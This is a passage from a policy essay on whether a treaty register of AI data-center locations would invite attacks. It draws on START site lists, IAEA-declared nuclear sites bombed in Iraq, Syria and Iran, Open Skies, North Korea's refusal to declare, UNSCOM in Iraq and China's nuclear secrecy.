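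Ukrainian drones hit Engels, one of Russia's declared bomber bases, in December 2022. Russia later moved many of its bombers to more distant airfields, and Ukraine hit some of the bombers there in June 2025. Bomber bases have long runways and large aircraft that are often parked outdoors, so Ukraine hardly needed a treaty list to find them. Putin complained about inspectors and Western help but did not blame the exchanged coordinates.

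New START expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast on arms control, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington preferred to work toward a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue at all.

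In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This agreement is still far from an exchange of data on bases.

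### How far data centers resemble silos

Exchanging silo locations was harmless mainly because each side already knew them, and the same is largely true of the biggest AI sites. Smaller sites, which a rival may not have found, are more like mobile missiles, for which the two sides declared only areas under START.

Rounding the coordinates would protect a data center less than it protected a silo. At 48 degrees north, the rounded position describes a rectangle of about 2.3 square kilometers, and a frontier data center would be easy to spot in any satellite picture of that area. Data centers are also not hardened, so damaging one takes much less force than destroying a silo, and Ukraine and Iran have both done it with drones.

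A counterforce strike was tempting because destroying silos reduced the number of missiles the victim could fire back. Destroying a data center leaves the victim's nuclear forces intact, but the victim may be less willing to use them. The attack could be limited, conventional and nearly bloodless, whereas a Soviet attack on the silos would have been nuclear war on American soil. A data-center owner without nuclear weapons or a committed ally has much less to deter an attacker with.

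A government that thought it was about to lose its missile silos might launch the missiles first. Each side knew this about the other, so vulnerable silos gave both a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Data centers are less destabilizing in this respect because they hold no missiles to launch. Their owner has no comparable reason to strike first, though it might rush to finish training a model before an attack came.

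Declared data-center locations compare least favorably with the START lists in the protections that accompanied them. The United States and Russia could still retaliate from submarines if they lost their silos, but AI programs have no equally secure reserve of computing power. START also limited the weapons that could destroy the listed sites, while the draft treaty to ban superintelligence would limit chips but not the missiles and drones that could hit a data center.

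The START lists went to a handful of governments, and New START had only two parties. A worldwide register of data centers would go to many more governments, so a rule against publishing coordinates would be harder to enforce.

An AI treaty could copy the right to suspend reporting in a crisis, but for data centers, suspension would protect only information that changes, such as which building is training a model. The other side would still know the locations already declared. Russia and the United States stopped updating each other in 2023, and three years later each still has the other's missile silo locations, nearly all of them correct.

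## Strikes on nuclear sites that were open to inspectors

The United States and Russia never attacked the bases on each other's START lists, but civilian nuclear programs have been less safe. Since 1980, attackers have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria, and in most cases the owner had declared the site to international inspectors. These attacks are a closer precedent for a strike on a declared data center than anything in the START record, because the attacker usually feared what the site might later produce and the owner had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

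### What a state declares under safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through declarations, accounting and inspections, together called safeguards. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to accept safeguards. The state lists its nuclear facilities, describes their designs and reports how much nuclear material it holds. Inspectors then compare the reports with what they can measure. They aim to detect missing material before the state could turn it into a bomb, so they check highly enriched uranium every month.

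Under the original rule, a state had to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. A stricter rule now requires the description as soon as the state decides to build. An optional additional agreement gives inspectors access to more places. Iran stopped applying the stricter rule and the additional agreement in February 2021, according to the IAEA director general's report to the agency's board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

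The IAEA keeps design information secret, but its board usually releases the director general's reports on Iran. The public June 2026 report lists all 22 facilities that Iran has declared and the town or complex where each is located, without coordinates or floor plans.

### The main attacks

| Site and date | Declared? | Attacker | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Yes | Iran | No clear public explanation; the two countries were at war |
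| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Israel | The reactor would make bombs for use against Israel |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran, 1984–88 | Yes, unfinished | Iraq | Part of the war with Iran |
| Tuwaitha and other sites, Iraq, 1991 | Tuwaitha yes, most others no | US-led coalition | To destroy Iraq's nuclear weapons program |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria, 2007 | No | Israel | None until 2018, then to remove a nuclear threat |
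| Natanz and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Israel and the United States | To stop Iran from building a bomb |
| Fordow, Iran, June 2025 | Yes, after its exposure in 2009 | Israel and the United States | The same |
| Natanz and the Khondab heavy-water plant, Iran, 2026 | Natanz yes; the agency does not class Khondab's plant as a nuclear facility | United States and Israel | To ensure that Iran never gets a nuclear weapon |
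| Darkhovin power plant, Iran, July 2026 | Yes, at an early stage of construction | United States, according to Iran | Unclear |

Two other attacks fit the pattern less well. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed, and Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant in 2022 to occupy it.

### Osirak

Osirak was a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center, just outside Baghdad. Iranian aircraft bombed it on September 30, 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, and did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it was fueled.

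Neither attacker needed information from the agency to find the reactor. France had sold it openly, and Iraq had been running a Soviet-built reactor on the same site since 1967. Inspectors had last visited in January 1981. Shortly after the Israeli raid, the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the board that the inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material, including the French fuel.

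The clean report did not reassure Israel, whose government argued that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors, or leave the treaty at three months' notice and keep whatever it had built. Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an agency inspector, told a US Senate committee that he too doubted inspectors would detect misuse. Eklund rejected that view. The dispute was over what Iraq would do in the future, which an inspection in January could not determine.

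Israel also said that the reactor would start up within months and that bombing it afterward would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. The expected startup date, unlike the reactor's location, therefore influenced when Israel attacked. A declaration of how a data center is being used could similarly influence the timing of an attack if a rival could learn from it when a training run would finish.

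### Iraq's other sites, and a reactor that Syria hid

Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr plant several times between 1984 and 1988. A German company had begun building it in the 1970s under a public contract, and the reactors held no fuel. Iraq was attacking many of Iran's industrial sites at the time, and nothing suggests that inspections would have affected its decision to bomb the plant.

In January 1991 the US-led coalition driving Iraq out of Kuwait bombed Tuwaitha, where the agency had verified Iraq's reactor fuel two months earlier. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began and eight when it ended, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites, sixteen of which they considered important.

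Iraq's declared center at Tuwaitha was among the first nuclear targets, while most of the secret ones escaped attack or were hit only late in the campaign. Declaring Tuwaitha did not cause the war, but other governments could see that secrecy had protected Iraq's weapons work better than openness. Secrecy did not protect a reactor in eastern Syria, which Israel destroyed in 2007 even though Syria had never declared it and had disguised it as an ordinary building. Journalists have reported that Israeli agents had copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer.

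Because Syria had hidden its site, no inspector had visited it before the strike and no report had cleared it. Few governments protested, and Syria did not receive the sympathy that Iraq had in 1981. Syria cleared the rubble, put up a new building and let the IAEA in once, in June 2008. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

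### How Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow became known

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan in 2000. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors began visiting the following year. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a reactor or bomb needs.

Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, is the clearest case of a site whose location rivals knew before it was declared. American, British and French intelligence services had been watching it for years when Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency about it on September 21, 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the three countries announced its existence. American officials believed that Iran had written because it knew the site had been discovered. Iran replied that the original rule did not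 require it to declare the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors first entered in October 2009 and kept visiting for more than 15 years.

Inspectors also learned a great deal about what the plants produced. From their work, the agency estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons normally use. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, or about 98%. The agency estimated Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, at all grades, at 9,874.9 kilograms.

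### June 12 and 13, 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. It cited Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, and found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. According to DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 in favor. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant.

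Israel attacked the next morning, and the campaign lasted until June 24. On June 22 the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Iran's foreign ministry accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of giving Israel its excuse. Grossi told Bloomberg that the agency's report could not justify any military action or amount to "a green light", according to UNN's *IAEA denies its report supported Israel's strike on Iran*.

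The vote and the attack were probably less closely linked than their timing suggests. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to attack in April 2025. An air campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to plan. The vote may have made the attack easier to defend abroad, but it cannot have prompted the decision.

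When Netanyahu announced the attack, he said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, close to the number implied by the stockpile in the inspectors' latest public report. Inspections had produced a precise and credible measure of the danger, and Israel used it. Without inspectors, Israel would still have had its own intelligence and might have assumed the danger was greater.

The choice of targets also suggests that the attackers did not simply work through the declared list. The list had 21 facilities, not counting the plant Iran had announced the day before. The attackers hit eight, including all three working enrichment plants, and left the other 13 alone, including the Bushehr power plant and the research reactor in Tehran. They also hit two workshops, in Karaj and Tehran, that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors had once monitored both under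 the 2015 nuclear deal but had lost access to such workshops in February 2021, so neither was on the list.

### Iran's charge against the agency

Five months later Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. He said they first struck a plant making fuel plates for the Tehran research reactor, and that information about its location was "held only by the IAEA" (Iran International, 2025). According to a transcript from IPIS (2025), a research institute of Iran's foreign ministry, he also complained that Iran was the only country whose data had been leaked and used as a reason for aggression.

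Grossi called such accusations "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post (2025), and said that the attacked sites were well known to the public, as was much of what happened inside them. He is plainly right about Natanz and Fordow. Eslami's example is somewhat stronger, because the fuel-plate plant is one of several facilities in a large complex at Isfahan, and the agency names the plant in its reports without saying which building it occupies. But Iran has published no evidence of a leak, and Israel has good sources of its own. In 2018 its spies stole Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel passed much of the material to the agency.

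One small incident made the accusation seem somewhat more plausible. After an inspection at Fordow on May 14, 2025, inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office on site. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) acknowledges the mistake. The pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that endangered its security, and the agency returned them on May 26, less than three weeks before the war. Iran later barred the two inspectors, which the agency considered unjustified because nobody had breached confidentiality.

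The agency also complained of leaks. According to JNS, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told reporters in June 2025 that Iranian authorities had held confidential agency documents some years earlier. After that, the agency could hardly promise that no other government would ever obtain its documents.

For a compute register, an accusation of leaking may matter almost as much as a real leak. An agency cannot prove that it did not pass on an address, and a government that has just lost a declared site has good reason to suspect it. The agency is partly protected if the declaration only repeats public facts, because it can answer, as Grossi did, that the information was already public. It could not say this about a small military data center whose location was known only from the register.

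### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The day before, in a report also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the director general had complained that Iran still gave no access to any of the bombed sites. American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva on February 26, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week.

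The agency soon saw in satellite pictures that entrance buildings at the larger Natanz plant were damaged. Iran reported more attacks on the Natanz site in March, and on March 27 an attack severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Iran reported an attack the same day on a uranium ore processing plant at Ardakan (Nuclear News, *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*, 2026). Several strikes landed on or near the grounds of Bushehr, the country's only working nuclear power plant. One destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. In April, UN Geneva (2026) reported that a fragment from a strike had killed one of the plant's guards. The agency detected no rise in radiation after that strike.

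In July, after a truce had broken down, Iran said that American strikes had hit the building site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026), from Iranian state television, stresses that the site was under safeguards. According to the agency, it was in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material. The second war therefore reached declared sites that had little to do with making a bomb.

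### Which programs attract attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the period from 1941 to 2000. For each year, they paired every country that had nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons with possible attackers, and recorded whether the possible attacker struck those facilities or seriously considered it. Including serious consideration adds data, since actual attacks are so rare, and covers cases such as the United States considering strikes on China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.

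Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things made a country more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it: a past violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the program, and foreign policies that were far apart. All three still mattered after the researchers allowed for the military cost of a strike and the general causes of war. These factors concern how threatened the attacker would feel if the other country had a bomb, not how easily the attacker could find the sites.

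The result fits Israel, Iraq and Iran well, and by the same logic a list of American data centers would matter much more to China than to Canada. The evidence calls for some caution, because governments that considered an attack and dropped the idea may never have opened their archives, and the study was not designed to test the effect of declarations.

The table of attacks is not enough to determine that effect either. Most of the bombed sites were on a declared list, but so are nearly all nuclear sites outside the countries with nuclear weapons. The agency applies safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and attackers have struck a few dozen of them at most. All of those were in countries at war or in a long, bitter feud with the attacker. Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands have had declared enrichment plants for decades, and nobody has bombed them.

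### Iraq after Osirak

UN Security Council Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on June 19, 1981, strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It described the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, recognized Iraq's right to redress, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel has never opened Dimona to IAEA inspectors. The United States took part in the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and could veto any similar resolution about them.

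Iraq stayed in the treaty and kept admitting inspectors after the raid, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that its actual nuclear program changed completely. Drawing on Iraqi scientists' accounts, she finds that before the raid Iraq had explored the possibility of a bomb but had no organized effort to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making one, and French technicians and inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and had him lead a secret enrichment program. Enrichment was slower and harder than using a reactor, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

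Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq wanted a bomb anyway and that Israel blocked its quickest route to one. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) supports the first claim with captured Iraqi records. Since the late 1970s, Saddam had been telling his advisers that a nuclear weapon would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of Israel's nuclear weapons.

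The two findings are compatible, since Saddam may have had the ambition before 1981 and supplied the money and organization only afterward. No one can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, and the Iraqi scientists had reasons to present their early work as innocent. There is much stronger evidence that the program became secret after the raid. Iraq did some of the secret research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings it did not show to the inspectors who checked the fuel. Outsiders learned the full extent of this research only from the UN inspections of the 1990s. An attack does not always lead to a secret program, as there is no sign that Syria rebuilt its reactor, though it was soon fighting a civil war.

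### Inspections in Iran since 2025

On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had already withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for restoring inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information.

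| Period | Access to Iran's declared facilities |
|---|---|
| Late June to late August 2025 | None |
| Late August to November 2025 | 7 of the 13 undamaged facilities |
| By February 27, 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once |
| March to November 2026 | Bushehr only |

Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities since June 2025. But before the second war, it had reopened every site the attackers had spared except the empty building site at Darkhovin. Inspectors lost almost all access after February 2026, though Bushehr, which depends on Russian fuel, has stayed open despite strikes on its grounds.

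In June 2026 this briefly seemed likely to change. The United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end the war, and Grossi said that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. An Iranian diplomat insisted that they could come only after a final agreement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fighting resumed within weeks.

The agency had directly verified 98% of Iran's most dangerous enriched uranium, but it now cannot give the size, composition or location of any of the country's enriched stock. Grossi told the Associated Press in April that much of the highly enriched uranium was probably still in the Isfahan complex, according to *UN nuclear chief* (2026). Satellite pictures from February had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels there. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By November inspectors had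 gone 17 months without a check that they should make monthly.

The new enrichment plant that Iran announced on June 12, 2025, is unusual among its declared sites because Iran has not revealed its location. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13 but cancelled when the bombing started. Iran has since told the agency that the plant was also attacked. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any uranium. Since the war, Iran has been unwilling to disclose the location.

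The attackers have lost information as well. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lost track of the uranium a year and a half earlier (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States had recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Iran objected to the reward in a letter and asked the agency to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited what it knew (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). American spies may well know more than the inspectors do, but the United States presumably would not have offered the reward if it had all the information it wanted.

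### Who may suspend inspections after an attack

Iran denies that it has suspended its obligations. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board in September that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". In this statement, published as *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), he cited the rules of treaty law that excuse a state when circumstances change fundamentally or performance becomes impossible. He also pointed out that the agency had stopped inspecting first. The agency maintains that nothing can suspend a safeguards agreement and that a state cannot make its cooperation depend on the end of threats.

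Both arguments have some force. A country cannot be expected to show inspectors around a site that another country is threatening to bomb again that month, and President Trump was publicly making such threats. But Grossi said as early as November 2025 that the safety problems at the bombed sites had mostly passed, and Iran has kept adding conditions. In August 2026 Eslami wanted an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By late November he said that the agency could not ask for inspections unless it condemned the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

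His first demand, at least, addressed a real gap. Iran's safeguards agreement, unlike START I, has no rules for suspending reporting in a crisis. Iran and the agency have therefore been arguing since July 2025 over whether a suspension is possible, and there is no deadline by which a suspension would have to end.

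## Governments that refused to declare, and inspections that served targeting

Iran declared its nuclear sites and quarreled with inspectors after other countries bombed the sites. Some governments have refused to hand over any list. The reason they give, or that others attribute to them, is often that an enemy would use the list to choose targets. This reason is hard to judge because a government that only wanted to keep building weapons in secret could make the same claim.

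### The Soviet Union and the first inspection plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which the United States would eventually give up its atomic bombs. An international authority would first take over dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, survey the world's uranium deposits and send inspectors into every country. The Soviet government wanted the United States to destroy its bombs sooner. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it was an American attempt to dominate the Soviet economy.

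The sociologist Edward Shils wrote in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) that Soviet leaders regarded their closed border as one of their most important defenses. He suggested they believed the Americans would not offer to give up the bomb if it were really so powerful, so the plan had to be a trick to send in agents who would "learn all about our resources and weaknesses". This is Shils's reconstruction, and no Soviet official is known to have put it that way. He also thought the leaders feared what their own citizens might learn from foreigners.

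The fear of attack had some basis. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an American war plan from January 1946 that named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year. The planners could find cities without inspectors, but they knew much less about military sites deep inside the Soviet Union.

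Better protection against targeting would probably not have saved the plan, however. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses Soviet cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But under the detailed Soviet proposal of June 1947, inspectors could normally have visited only declared plants, so they could have missed a secret one. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

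### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph them from the air. He presented this as protection against surprise attack. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) quotes the detailed American version of the proposal, which included a full list of military plants and installations with their locations. Each side could check the list with ground observers and unlimited flights, with a representative of the host country aboard.

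The best-known Soviet reply is Nikita Khrushchev's remark that the offer was "nothing more than a bald espionage plot". The phrase comes from Eisenhower's 1963 memoirs. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower gave his advisers a milder account a week after the summit, in which Khrushchev called the proposal impractical and mainly propaganda.

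Soviet leaders first objected publicly that photography would not work, because both countries were so large that either could hide anything. They also complained that the plan ignored American bases in other countries and did nothing to reduce weapons. In the following fall and winter, they charged that it would help the US Air Force identify targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956). The magazine thought that Moscow had become bolder because the plan was proving unpopular even with America's allies. The Soviets may therefore have made the argument about targets partly for tactical reasons, but they were right that the plan would help the Air Force identify them.

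On the eve of the offer, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote privately in a *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955) that military advisers agreed the United States would learn more than the Soviet Union. The magazine explained that anybody could photograph nearly all of America by hiring a private plane, while Soviet defenses shot down aircraft that flew far past the border. After visiting the Soviet Union, Air Force chief Twining advised the president in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force* to use further exchange visits to raise American knowledge of Soviet air power to the level of Soviet knowledge of America's.

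The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), a declassified file, also contains the planning papers for Open Skies. They list what the United States needed to know about, including bomber bases, nuclear weapons storage sites, submarine bases, weapons factories and launch sites for long-range missiles. The papers call these "critical intelligence targets", meaning places to watch for signs of a Soviet attack, and do not discuss bombing them. But American commanders would also have wanted to destroy those places first in a war, so the same list would have served for both warning and targeting.

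Some Americans also feared the plan. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs all at once during supposedly peaceful flights. Dulles replied that the flights might need relatively few planes.

In November 1956 Moscow offered to allow aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the East-West border in Europe, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*. Measured from the border between the two Germanys, this zone would have ended near the Soviet frontier. NATO could have watched the armies facing it, but not the bomber bases and nuclear plants in the Soviet interior.

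The Soviet fear was reasonable in 1955. The United States had many more nuclear weapons and knew little about where the Soviet ones were, so a list would have added a great deal of targeting information. But refusing delayed American surveillance only briefly. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and satellites followed in 1960, so the United States got its photographs without having to accept Soviet flights in return.

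### North Korea in 2018

After Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018, American officials pressed North Korea for a written account of its nuclear weapons, production plants and missiles. Talks in July broke down over the request, which North Korea called a "gangster-like demand", as Good Morning America reported.

Kim's refusal is famous for the argument that such a declaration would give an enemy a list of targets, but the evidence that he said this is thin. Kile, in *North Korean–US nuclear diplomacy*, a chapter in the 2019 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writes that Kim "reportedly" said it, citing a Newsweek story. SIPRI dropped that word in its next yearbook and attributed the argument to Kim directly. Davenport (2018), in *U.S., North Korea at Odds Over Talks*, presented it as an inference, writing that Pyongyang "may fear"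 handing over a targeting list, given the loose talk of preventive strikes in Trump's administration.

*North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list* (2018), a Japanese newspaper report republished by Asia News Network, gives a fuller account of Kim's reasons, based on anonymous sources. On October 7 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Kim for at least part of the list. Kim answered that without trust the United States would call any list unreliable and demand another, and that the two countries "would end up having a battle". He wanted sanctions relief and a declaration ending the Korean War. The report does not mention targets.

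North Korea also had a reason not to argue publicly that a list would expose its secret sites. That August its state news agency had dismissed reports of secret nuclear facilities as "a fiction", and the argument would have contradicted that denial.

Whether or not Kim said it, he had reason for the fear. In 2017 the Trump administration had emphasized the option of a preventive strike. John Bolton led the push for a declaration as national security adviser. Weeks before Trump appointed him, he had published an article making the legal case for striking North Korea first. He also recommended Libya's 2003 disarmament as a model. In 2011 NATO bombed the forces of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels killed him.

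The United States already knew some of what a North Korean declaration would have contained. Researchers had used open sources to locate a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson. Trump said the Americans surprised the North Koreans with evidence of other secret sites at the Hanoi summit in February 2019 (Fortune, 2019). A declaration would have added more about warheads and mobile missiles. North Korea had a few dozen warheads at most, so an attacker who learned where it kept them might have hoped to destroy nearly all of them.

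The demand for a list was not the only obstacle to an agreement. In November 2018 Vice President Mike Pence said that the United States would not insist on a complete list before the second summit, in Hanoi. The summit failed anyway, because North Korea offered to close only its Yongbyon complex in return for sanctions relief and the United States wanted it to give up more. The impasse led to a proposal that North Korea hand over a sealed declaration and open it in stages.

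### The inspectors in Iraq

Iraq provides the strongest evidence that inspections can help an attacker. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. On December 15, 1998, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew his inspectors (Air University, 2005). The next day the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign.

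A month later, Arkin (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that one of the main targets on the first evening was Saddam Hussein's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad. The media watchdog FAIR quotes Arkin as writing that an "unprecedented intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM" had convinced "national security insiders" that bombing Saddam's inner circle would unbalance him.

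According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American government acknowledged installing equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. In a press report that the Global Policy Forum republished, officials explained that the inspectors had tried to penetrate Iraqi security units because those units also hid the banned weapons. Desert Fox then struck such forces, including the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

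Two further claims remain allegations. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM and, without its knowledge, intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units that had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. Arkin and others in the press have also claimed that planners used information gathered through UNSCOM to choose targets, but there has been no official admission.

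That claim is still likely to be true. The same guards protected the weapons and the president, so anyone who had traced their movements to find hidden documents would also have known where to bomb. Planners with that knowledge had no obvious reason to ignore it. The evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for Iran's later charge that the IAEA helped its attackers.

American agencies learned about the security units more from equipment and people inside Iraq than from its declarations. For AI, inspectors and their instruments are therefore a separate danger from the register. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept traffic between chips, and a government might well suspect that a rival's technicians had built something extra into them.

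The affair damaged inspections long after the four days of bombing. In January 1999 the Washington Post reported, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had "convincing evidence" that inspectors had helped American efforts against the regime. His spokesman denied it. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) blamed Desert Fox for the "death" of UNSCOM, which never returned to Iraq. Its successor did not get in until November 2002, and even then its head, Hans Blix, said he could not rule out spies on his team.

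Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM long before the reports of spying, so the commission might have failed even without those reports. But after it failed, nobody inspected Iraq's suspected weapons sites for almost four years. During that time American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons, and this conclusion became the main public argument for the 2003 invasion.

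### China's small arsenal

China has never published how many nuclear warheads it has or where it keeps them. When it first tested a bomb, in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Keeping that promise meant it had to survive an attack before it could retaliate, so China relied on tunnels, mobile missiles and secrecy to protect a small force. Its officials argue that the United States and Russia, which have much larger arsenals, should reduce theirs first.

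Some simple arithmetic explains why secrecy matters more to a small force. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one it can locate. If the attacker knows where all 20 are, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying every missile is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If the attacker does not know where two of the smaller country's missiles are, at least those two survive, so it has no chance of destroying them all. A country with 1,000 missiles would keep about 50 on average even if the attacker had a complete list of their locations. Full disclosure could therefore leave the smaller country unable to retaliate, while the larger one would still have dozens of missiles.

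The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has described China's nuclear strategy as leaving an attacker unsure whether it could destroy all of China's weapons. This does not require China to hide every missile. In 2021 American researchers found about 230 new silos in commercial satellite images of two desert sites, and soon afterward they found a third group of silos. They could see the silos but could not tell which ones held missiles.

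Secrecy has also had a downside for China, since American planners tend to prepare for high estimates of what they can't count. The case for secrecy is weaker than it used to be, because the Pentagon thinks China now has more than 600 warheads.

### The side with less compute

A government that is behind in AI could make the same argument against declaring its data centers, but the argument only partly applies. China does not rely on data centers to deter an attack, so declaring them would not create anything like the 36% chance of being disarmed. Losing them would delay China's AI development, and China might lose its place in the AI race.

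China's stronger complaint would be that exchanging only addresses would require it to reveal more than the United States, because American sites are easier to find in public records. Such an agreement would repeat the Open Skies bargain, and China would have good reason to refuse it.

But the side that is behind also has more reason to worry about what it cannot see. Public records do not show what American companies are training, and a Chinese government that feared a sudden breakthrough might care more about getting reliable information on that training than about keeping its own data-center locations secret. The United States would benefit too, since its officials did not foresee DeepSeek's success. In this respect, the side that is behind could gain the most from a declaration that covered how the largest sites were being used and that inspectors could check.

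Limits on the stronger side would also make disclosure easier to accept. The Soviet complaint about "control without disarmament" was partly a pretext, but it had some basis, because in 1955 American officials had not agreed among themselves on what reductions would follow inspection. If China declared its data centers while American training remained unlimited, it would be exposed to attack and still behind. If a treaty capped training in both countries, China would at least get a slower rival in return.

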